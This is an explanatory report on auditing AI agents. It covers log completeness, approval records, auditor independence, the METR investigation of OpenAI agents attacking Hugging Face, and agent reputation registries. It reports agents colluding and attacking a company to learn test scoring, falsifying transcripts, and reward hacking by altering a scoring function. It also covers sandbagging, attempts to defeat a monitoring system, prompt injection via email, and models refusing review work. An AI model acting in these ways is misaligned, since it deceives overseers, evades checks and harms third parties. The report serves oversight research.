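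The auditor can also compare the records with a list of what should have happened. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) measures coverage as the share of expected events that appear in the records. If a billing system gave the agent 40 invoices to email and the gateway's log shows 38 delivered, coverage is 95%. The expected number has to come from outside the log, because an auditor who used the number of logged emails as the total would always get 100%.

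When no gateway records everything, auditors can estimate how many entries are missing by comparing two incomplete logs. Suppose one log contains 90 emails, another contains 80, and 72 appear in both. If each log loses entries at random and independently of the other, the total is about 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100. The two logs together contain 98 different emails, so about two are missing from both.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested a version of this method on a live system while repeatedly interrupting its logging programs. The estimated range included the true number in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro had excluded 23 other runs for data problems. Counting those as failures lowers the share to 90%, which is too close to the 90% target to show that the method met it. In a simulation where losses were a fifth more common among actions that one of the records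 couldn't show, the range included the true number only 19% of the time, and nothing in the output indicated the problem. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't support the March claim, because it wouldn't show whether the two missing emails had grants.

An independent record also has to show that a person approved each email's recipient and attachment, which are the details that matter under P-7. A log that omits the recipient would look the same whether the user had approved an email to the firm's lawyer or to a journalist. Instead of approving every email separately, people can approve a batch of documents for one recipient under P-7, which reduces the number of prompts and still leaves a record that an auditor can check.

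Finally, the auditor must establish that the log is complete, separately from establishing that it hasn't been altered. Dai and colleagues showed that a hash chain can pass verification even when the log is incomplete. Adding signatures and checkpoints doesn't change that. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder, lists completeness as a "non-goal".

Entries can also disappear without dishonesty. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studies a program that allows or refuses an agent's tool calls and saves each decision to a hash chain before answering. In 70 runs on one laptop, Shaw crashed, froze or disconnected parts of the system while it handled 155,946 requests. Every decision that reached the agent's software was in the chain. But with a faster database setting that confirms an entry before it is safely on disk, crashes erased seven decisions that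 had already been sent, and the chains still passed verification.

A server built like Shaw's would give the auditor in State C good reason to believe that the log of grants was complete, but it wouldn't show what the agent did next. A recorded "allow" doesn't mean that the action took place, because the chain contained 287 decisions for requests that got no answer and 4,548 that arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting.

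### Why a claim is easier to refute than to support

One unapproved email contradicts the March claim, however many others complied. In State C, the gateway and the agent's own log show that the agent sent the email, and a complete log of grants shows that nobody approved it through the server, so no further record could make the claim true. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery in March with a grant. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) applies the same rule to teams of agents, where one confirmed violation decides the verdict on a run, but a clean verdict requires a definite result from every relevant check.

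Because of this asymmetry, a sample can refute such a claim but can't fully support it. Suppose the agent sent 400 emails in March and four broke the policy. An auditor who checked 100 at random would miss all four about 31% of the time. Financial auditors accept this risk and ignore errors too small to matter, but Zhao doesn't consider sampling or the size of errors.

Claiming that "every" email complied is also risky for an operator, because one noncompliant email in a million disproves the claim as surely as half a million would. A claim that at least 99.9% of emails complied would be more useful to customers, although it would need a different decision rule.

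### What happens if the assumptions fail

Zhao's proofs depend on several assumptions about who can be trusted, including that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never invents them. Dai and colleagues easily made a harness invent a sentence, so this assumption won't always hold. If an agent can invent actions, its own log entry no longer proves that it sent the email in State C. The auditor would need the gateway to record which program sent it.

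The proofs also assume that independent writers record everything accurately. If the authorization server fails to log a real grant, a compliant email will look like a violation. If the gateway misses an email, the auditor may support a false claim. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) points out that a false record of a decision can pass every automated check, and found that a format check accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope were all blank. An auditor can expose such errors only with evidence from outside the record, such as the recipient's copy of the email.

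If the gateway's operators collude with the audited party, they can leave out the same email, and the auditor must again rely on one party's word. Zhao treats a gateway as independent even if another team in the same firm runs it, but the firm's clients would still have to trust the firm.

Finally, the proofs hold only if an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner. If a colleague approved a request on the owner's unlocked computer, the grant would be genuine and all the logs would match, but the auditor would attribute the approval to someone who never saw the request.

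### Six common claims and their limits

Zhao applies the method to six claims that operators often make. The table lists the evidence each claim needs and what an audit still cannot determine with it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Run records showing the same versions of the model, tools and controls as those in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
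| "Every external action is logged" | A two-way comparison with an independent record | Actions that bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission" | A valid grant covering the details of each one | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy in force, applied to the records for the previous two claims | Rules about meaning |
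| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | A checkpoint held by another party, plus an independent record | Proof that tampering is impossible, and events that no second record covers |
| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege" (excessive permissions) | The exact version tested, a comparison with a trivial method on each data source, and a repeat of the test | Performance in a new deployment or on new data |

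Checking an agent against its documentation can miss how its operator runs it, even though this sounds like the easiest claim to check. Draft templates from NIST, the US standards agency, cover only datasets and models, and leave whole systems for later. An agent could match such a document exactly even if its operator had switched off the approval step.

An audit of approvals can't show what the approver understood. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send that auditor "report.csv", a file it has built from the raw invoices. The recipient is permitted and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's instructions.

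The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them forbidden. They divided the volunteers into four groups and showed each group a different approval screen.

| What the approval screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 57% |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 68% |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 77% |
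| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 82% |

The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, and unpaid volunteers may be less careful than employees. Still, P-7 requires little more than the exact details of the action, and people who were shown those details approved 43% of the forbidden requests. All of these approvals would appear valid in a log. Similarly, if the accounting firm's employee had approved the stranger's address without noticing the mistake, sending the tax file there would have complied with P-7.

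Some users don't look at requests at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. An operator could save each approval screen and the response time. The saved screen would show what the user had a chance to read, and a response within half a second would be good evidence that they hadn't read it.

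The records also can't establish intent or legal responsibility. Brömme notes that a signature doesn't show what the signer intended. P-7 is only the firm's own rule, and an email can comply with a firm's policy and still be illegal, or violate it without breaking any law.

Nian and colleagues leave rules about meaning out of their scheme because a program can't easily check them. A person reading an email can often tell whether it breaks such a rule. Language models would be a cheaper way to check thousands of emails, but so far they have been unreliable. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used one to check a flight-booking agent against four rules that needed judgement, such as obtaining explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Two people labelled 208 cases and agreed on nearly all of them, but the model matched their shared answer in only 39.6%.

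Replacing a question about meaning with a simpler one sometimes helps. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), people reviewed 120 simulated customer-service conversations. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling an ineligible booking. A language model that read the conversations passed at least 10 of the 11. A short program caught all 11 by checking only whether the task called for a change and whether the agent had made one. However, the program used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was called for, and a business dealing with real customers has no such key.

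Comparing logs cannot reveal actions that no log records. An agent with a web browser could paste a client's file into an online form, and the mail gateway would have no record of it. The firm could still truthfully claim that every external email had a valid grant. But the client cares whether the file left the firm, so the claim needs to cover every route by which the file could leave, with an independent record for each.

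A good test result may also be a poor guide to how a method will perform in a new deployment. Zhao reran part of CatchBench, the same group's benchmark for methods that detect agents with more permissions than they need. The benchmark scores each method from 0 to 1, with deductions for misses and false alarms. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall, only slightly better than the 0.601 for flagging every agent. Its scores on the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and flagging every agent scored slightly higher on two of them. On one source, a method that looked only at the order of items in the configuration scored 1. A high score on that source therefore reflects how the researchers built the dataset and gives a buyer little reason to expect the same result on its own agents.

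## How independent and well equipped the auditor is

The accounting firm's client has little reason to trust the firm's audit of itself. An outside auditor would be more credible, but it might depend on the firm for its fees or lack the power to obtain the records. The table compares five kinds of organisation that could audit agents.

| Auditor | What it can compel | What may bias it |
|---|---|---|
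| Agent store | Developers must submit their files to get a listing, but the store has no hold over agents distributed elsewhere | It benefits from a large catalogue and may sell competing agents |
| Private firm that the audited company pays | Only what the contract grants | It wants the company to hire it again |
| Industry consortium | Whatever its members have agreed to | Members judge their own products and those of their rivals |
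| State body | Whatever the law provides, which can include records, inspections and penalties | Political pressure, or closeness to the industry |
| Non-profit evaluator | Nothing, unless the company agrees | It needs the company's continued cooperation |

Stores already do part of this work, but a store that reports many malicious skills also reveals that its own catalogue is unsafe. Private firms can start quickly and often know the technology well. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, it hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A company that commissions such a check can usually decide what the advisers examine, and it can choose different advisers next time. The consortium remains a suggestion by Wu and colleagues. Its manufacturers would share an interest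 in lenient standards for themselves and strict ones for newcomers.

Normally, only the state can compel an uncooperative company, but the law can also give such powers to a private organisation. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that, under a 2002 law, a private non-profit corporation oversees the auditors of American public companies. It decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. But the companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Congress did not adopt a proposal to make them change auditors regularly.

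METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can manage without the companies' fees, but it still needs their permission to access their models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR also discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their connection to the effective altruism movement, which has long campaigned about the risks of AI.

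According to an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its recent work comes much closer to an audit. Gyges is right that METR has no power to stop a company, but an evaluator without that power can still publish information the company would have preferred to keep private.

### When the audited firm no longer chooses the auditor

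The best evidence on how much it matters who pays the auditor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there must submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Taking the readings properly would have cost far more, so some auditors presumably made them up.

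The researchers worked with the state regulator and included all 473 plants subject to the rule in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the roughly 24,000 that the other plants reported paying.
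- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

At the plants that kept the old system, the audits were nearly useless. Auditors reported that 7% of them exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat readings showed that 59% did. For 73% of the plants, the auditors reported readings just under the limit, where a false reading was unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

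Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them. This suggests that the improvement came from the new arrangement and not from better auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

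Because the researchers introduced the four parts together, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from taking away the plants' choice of auditor. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would do little if auditors could still win contracts by being known as lenient. An AI company that paid its evaluator through a neutral fund but changed nothing else would be copying only a small part of the design.

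Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and agents are harder to measure than factory chimneys. An engineer can compare a pollution reading with a legal limit, and a second engineer can repeat the reading ten days later with the same equipment. An agent may behave differently the second time, and there is no agreed way to measure much of what people want to know about it. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas far fewer organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, so assigning auditors at random would achieve little. The plants also had good reason to fear an honest report, because about 10% of them had lost their water or electricity supply as a penalty in the previous year.

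The repeat checks should transfer best to audits of stored records. A second auditor could compare a random fifth of the accounting firm's emails with the grants that authorised them. The records stay the same, so if the two auditors disagreed, at least one would be wrong. If an auditor falsified ten results, each with an independent 20% chance of a second check, the chance that none would be rechecked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But a repeat check can't reveal an email that is missing from every record, so the firm would still need a second writer.

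### Grading an auditor's independence

An auditor of agents can lack independence even if the audited company doesn't pay its fee. It may use the same model as the agent it is checking, or rely on records that the company could have changed. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of its principal (who controls the auditor), its substrate (the technology the auditor shares with the agent) and its evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

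| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote the account itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, but the same tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider, who controls the logs |
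| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service, with a different model family, vendor and tools | The provider, by inventing a record before anyone signs it |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, which appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No AI component, and the auditor has its own route to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the records |

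If a regulator appoints the auditor for the accounting firm's agent, the audit earns a 3 for the principal. But if the auditor uses the same model as the agent and relies on the agent's own account of what it did, the audit gets a 0 on the other two grades and a 0 overall.

Sharing a model matters because the auditor may then have the same blind spots. If a hidden instruction in an email deceives the agent, it will probably deceive a copy of the agent too. Let *p* be the probability that the agent misses a fault, and suppose the auditor is equally likely to miss it. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The probability that both miss the fault is:

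*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.2, the agent and the auditor both miss 4% of faults when ρ is 0, 12% when it is 0.5 and 20% when it is 1. The agent alone would miss 20%, so an auditor whose misses are perfectly correlated with the agent's catches no faults that the agent missed.

Adding more auditors of the same kind doesn't help much. If *n* auditors have misses with correlation ρ, the number of independent auditors they are worth is:

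*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten auditors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand to slightly less than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose votes were equivalent to about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. The judges were scoring text, not auditing agents, but the result suggests that using models from several vendors still leaves a good deal of overlap. Even auditors with no shared components can make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated.

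Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a typical internal audit would find and report only 5.9% of the faults that an agent had missed, even among faults that left a trace in the provider's logs. In this example, the company's own audit team uses a second agent from the same model family. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the values behind the 5.9%, and nobody has measured it in a real audit. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, so the second agent catches 9.9% of the faults the first one missed. They also assume that the team reports 60% of those catches, which gives 5.9%. Other values they consider plausible give results between 2.0% and 15.7%. The calculation leaves out anything the human team would find for itself.

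In the same model, an outside firm using the agent's own model family would report 8.9% of the missed faults in its worst category, while an internal team using different technology and well-protected records would report 51.6%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a company might improve its audits more by changing the auditor's tools than by hiring outsiders who use the same ones.

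However, using the lowest grade as the overall grade can be misleading. The internal team in this comparison gets an overall grade of 1, yet in the model it does better than an audit graded 2 in every column, which would report 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, which is sensible. Their model also ignores false findings, so an auditor that accused every agent of every violation would appear to do very well.

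### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, is unusually frank about how the investigators worked and what they could not establish.

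Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, although OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. Their evidence consisted of transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators learned about their evidence |
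|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | They couldn't tell how complete it was and drew no confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | It covered only a minority of the activity in the attack, about 30% by OpenAI's later count |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | It covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board, and agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

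The investigators tested the final set of transcripts by having an AI model search it for the source of 100 random messages from the board. The model found the exact action behind 93 messages and the probable agent behind another six. This is a good way to check for completeness. Without the later visits, the investigators would have had to publish an account based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

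METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. At first, the investigators could process 40 million tokens (word fragments) a minute. OpenAI raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. A less cooperative company could have slowed the investigation considerably by leaving the limit at 40 million. OpenAI also let the investigators speak in some depth with nine of its researchers.

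OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. These didn't include whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, or what happened after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it let the report quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning. METR states that, apart from what the report points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

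Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also points out the limited dates. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, is harsher and wants investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air accidents, by law if companies won't agree to it. Some pending bills would require outside verification.

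METR also acknowledges that the investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who could demand access wouldn't have had this worry.

The investigators also had far more transcripts than they could read, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them and select passages for people to check. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but it missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis was often written from the point of view of the agent in the transcript, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's plainly malicious act was deceptive. The investigators ran twelve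 systematic searches of the transcripts but did not have time to use much of the output from three of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice to read the transcripts, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. METR didn't notice the model lying about what it had read, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, because agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of them, or about 7%. An earlier search for deception had missed these entries. The ones that investigators eventually found were all small, obvious tests, and the investigators could have missed more skilful falsifications.

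By Ghanem and Al-Bander's criteria, METR would probably earn a 2 for who controlled it, since it is a separate organisation but couldn't enforce its access. It would get no more than a 1 for technology, because it shared technology with the agents, and a 1 for evidence, because OpenAI supplied the records. The overall grade would therefore be 0 or 1. The investigation still established a great deal, partly because people read many of the important passages themselves and kept asking for more data. A low grade shows where errors are likely, and METR's readers can judge the findings better because the report describes those weaknesses.

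### What access an assessor needs

In early 2026, before the incident, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in its previous assessments. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but couldn't make them very hard to shut down.

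In July, METR called on companies to keep a systematic log of incidents in which agents violate human intentions and to open the worst ones to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The August investigation answered only some of the questions METR had wanted such inquiries to cover. It did not address whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behaviour.

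METR's investigation shows why an assessor needs the right to ask for more data after seeing the first batch, and enough time to use it. After the first visit, METR asked OpenAI for a broader set of data to check whether it had seen all the relevant activity. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing transcripts because collecting the rest would take substantial time. It supplied most of the data METR wanted in mid-August, after both had found how much was missing.

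Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting broader access, similar to an employee's, and would publish its results. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), the team has six members and uses Anthropic's hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

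On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Employee-like access should improve the evidence, because assessors can look for records themselves instead of relying on the company's selection. But they still depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects to the comparison because METR's authority depends on Anthropic, while a regulator has authority regardless of the bank's consent.

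Assessors who have access still need to know what to check. In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators in the Hugging Face case, argues that companies make few structured claims about risk that anybody could verify or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) likewise considers how outsiders' access can produce useful results. METR has published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the danger of losing control of AI.

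Auditors can answer narrow questions more easily than broad ones. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. Such a test can reveal particular weaknesses for OpenAI to fix, but it can't rule out others.

### AI models as auditors

The Hugging Face investigators had no measured error rate for the model that read their transcripts. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well models do this kind of work. They gave five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, transcripts that METR had collected from agents working on test tasks. People had already labelled misconduct in these transcripts, and Hall and Thompson compared the models' verdicts with those labels.

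With false alarms allowed on 5% of the innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides how capable it is. In one of the easier cases, o3, an older OpenAI model, had changed a shared scoring function so that every answer would pass. All the models recognised the trick, which o3 had also described in its written reasoning.

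The result for sandbagging may not apply to real cases. Researchers typically create the examples by telling a model to sabotage a task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning. An agent that hid its abilities without being told to might leave different traces. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but anyone planning to use a model as an auditor should check whether it will refuse before there is an incident to investigate.

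The models could catch more sandbagging only by raising more false alarms, which already outnumber correct detections when misconduct is rare. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable when an auditor has to find nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

It may seem odd that a model can be good at the second task and poor at the first. Suppose it catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and that it flags 8% of all the runs at a company. If *x* is the share of runs that are bad, then:

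0.80*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*) = 0.08

The solution is *x* = 0.04, so 4% of the runs are bad. In 1,000 runs, the model would raise 80 alarms, of which 48 would be false, and it would miss eight of the 40 bad runs. Nobody could fairly punish an operator over one of those alarms, but the estimate of 4% would still be right. This method works only if the model makes errors at the same rate on the company's runs as on the test set, so people would have to label a sample of the new runs to check.

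Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model judges another model from the same company fairly. As a precaution, an auditor could use two models from different companies. If their judgments had the same correlation as those of the panel of AI judges, 0.44, the two would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent readers.

### The limits of human reviewers

METR's investigators were specialists who could question OpenAI's researchers and ask for more data. Most people who check an agent's work are in a much weaker position. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, examines human oversight in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists give coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, ordinary research tasks such as running an analysis or plotting a graph. They then examine the results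 and logs to decide whether a scientist would accept the method.

Some agents appeared to have completed a task but had taken a shortcut, used misaligned data or relied on a faulty reference. The reviewers could discover this only by closely examining how the agent had reached its answer. A manager who saw only the finished graph would have been unlikely to notice.

Passi and Singh identify four conditions for effective oversight. People need to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it, yet companies often supply one, or an approval prompt, and call this human oversight. A review after the event comes too late to meet the last condition.

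Passi and Singh argue that more reliable agents may be harder to oversee, because people become complacent when a system nearly always works. This is plausible, but their fieldwork among specialists in a laboratory can't show how often it happens elsewhere. Even people who know that something may be wrong can miss it. Dai and colleagues' panel, for example, missed most of the altered records.

If a company relies on such a reviewer anyway, the reviewer may take the blame when something goes wrong. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people who are held responsible for failures that others did more to cause. The accounting firm's employee could become one if the firm treated her click on "approve" as proof of oversight but hadn't given her the time or information to check the recipient.

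Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give reviewers training, time and the authority to act on what they find. They also recommend audit rights, including an independent review and access to the records of an incident. A small accounting firm can't send investigators to its model provider for six days, but it could ask for these rights in its contracts with the agent's developer and the mail service. It would have to do so before anything went wrong, because afterwards the two companies might have no duty to hand over their records.

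## Credibility scores for agents, developers and users

A credibility score is a number or grade that summarises how far to trust an agent, a developer or a user. A small accounting firm, for example, can't investigate every company that sells an email agent, so it is more likely to look for a score. Scores can draw on several kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness.

| Input | What it is evidence of | How it can mislead |
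|---|---|---|
| Audit findings | The agent met stated criteria on a certain date | The developer chose a lenient auditor, or changed the agent afterwards |
| Customer ratings | Customers were satisfied | The ratings are fake, or customers didn't notice a fault |
| Verified transactions | Somebody paid the agent | The owner paid itself |
| Incident history | The agent has caused known harm | The owner hid incidents or started again under a new name |
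| Money staked | The owner has something to lose | The owner could steal more than the stake |

A score can help the firm choose among forty agents that all passed a pass-or-fail audit, because it can rank them. It can also change after every job, whereas a certificate stays the same until the next audit.

A single credibility score hides its component scores. Suppose one agent gets 90 for customer satisfaction and 30 for security, and another gets 60 for both. With equal weights, both score 60, but a firm that handles tax files should choose the second. A single score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) therefore treats the level of a reputation and the depth of the record as separate quantities, because a 95 from three customers is weaker evidence than a 95 from 3,000. A useful score would include the level, the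 depth of the record and the component scores.

If scores describe only individual agents, a developer could publish twenty, withdraw those that customers dislike, and leave only good scores on display. A score for the developer should count the withdrawn agents too.

### The ERC-8004 registries

The main real example is ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it in August 2025, and it went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It has three registries:

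- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token, which the owner can sell or give away. The token points to a registration file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where other programs can reach it.
- The reputation registry stores feedback. Each record contains a value and up to two labels for what the value measures, and it can link to a file with further details, such as proof of payment.
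- The validation registry would store the results of independent checks, for example by someone who reruns the agent's work.

In the original draft, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version in use has neither restriction. Agents can no longer stop unhappy clients from rating them, but anyone who can pay the transaction fee can rate an agent they have never used.

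Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3%, 4% and 15% of those on the three chains, respectively, had a valid registration file that declared a service. The validation registry was not yet running on any of the chains, so people could judge an agent only by its ratings.

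### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for trusting an agent's average rating, and the reputation registry met none of them. The values must be comparable, a few dishonest ratings must not be able to move the average far, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it gains.

The values aren't comparable because reviewers can enter almost any number. Some rate agents from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, while others record response times or whether an agent was reachable. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures. Values with the same label may also use different scales. On Ethereum, half the values labelled "review" were 4 or lower, and a quarter were 86 or higher. The standard deliberately leaves these choices open so developers can record whatever they find useful, and other services are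 meant to turn the records into scores.

The second condition fails because the registry's own summary is a plain average. Suppose an agent has 10 ratings averaging 70, and its owner wants to reach 90. Without a cap on values, one extra rating *v* is enough:

(10 × 70 + *v*) ÷ 11 = 90

The solution is *v* = 290. If the registry capped values at 100, the owner would need *k* ratings of 100:

(10 × 70 + 100*k*) ÷ (10 + *k*) = 90

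This gives *k* = 20, which takes more work, but still not much. The same method can also lower an agent's average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

The median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, protects an agent's score from one absurd rating but not from many plausible ones. If all ten honest ratings were 70, adding a rating of 290 would leave the median at 70. Adding 11 ratings of 100 instead would raise it to 100, whereas the capped average needed 20 such ratings to reach 90.

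Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or an average that excludes extreme ratings, capping values, and limiting how much each reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. These measures are sensible, but most agents have too few ratings for any formula to make their scores much more reliable. Rated agents had an average of 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain and 4.3 on Base. Where ratings used a 0-to-100 scale, one extra rating of 100 would have raised the typical agent's score to 90 on every chain.

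The table gives the results for the other two conditions, along with the share of reviewers that Xiong and colleagues suspect of working together.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Typical cost of moving a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
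| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

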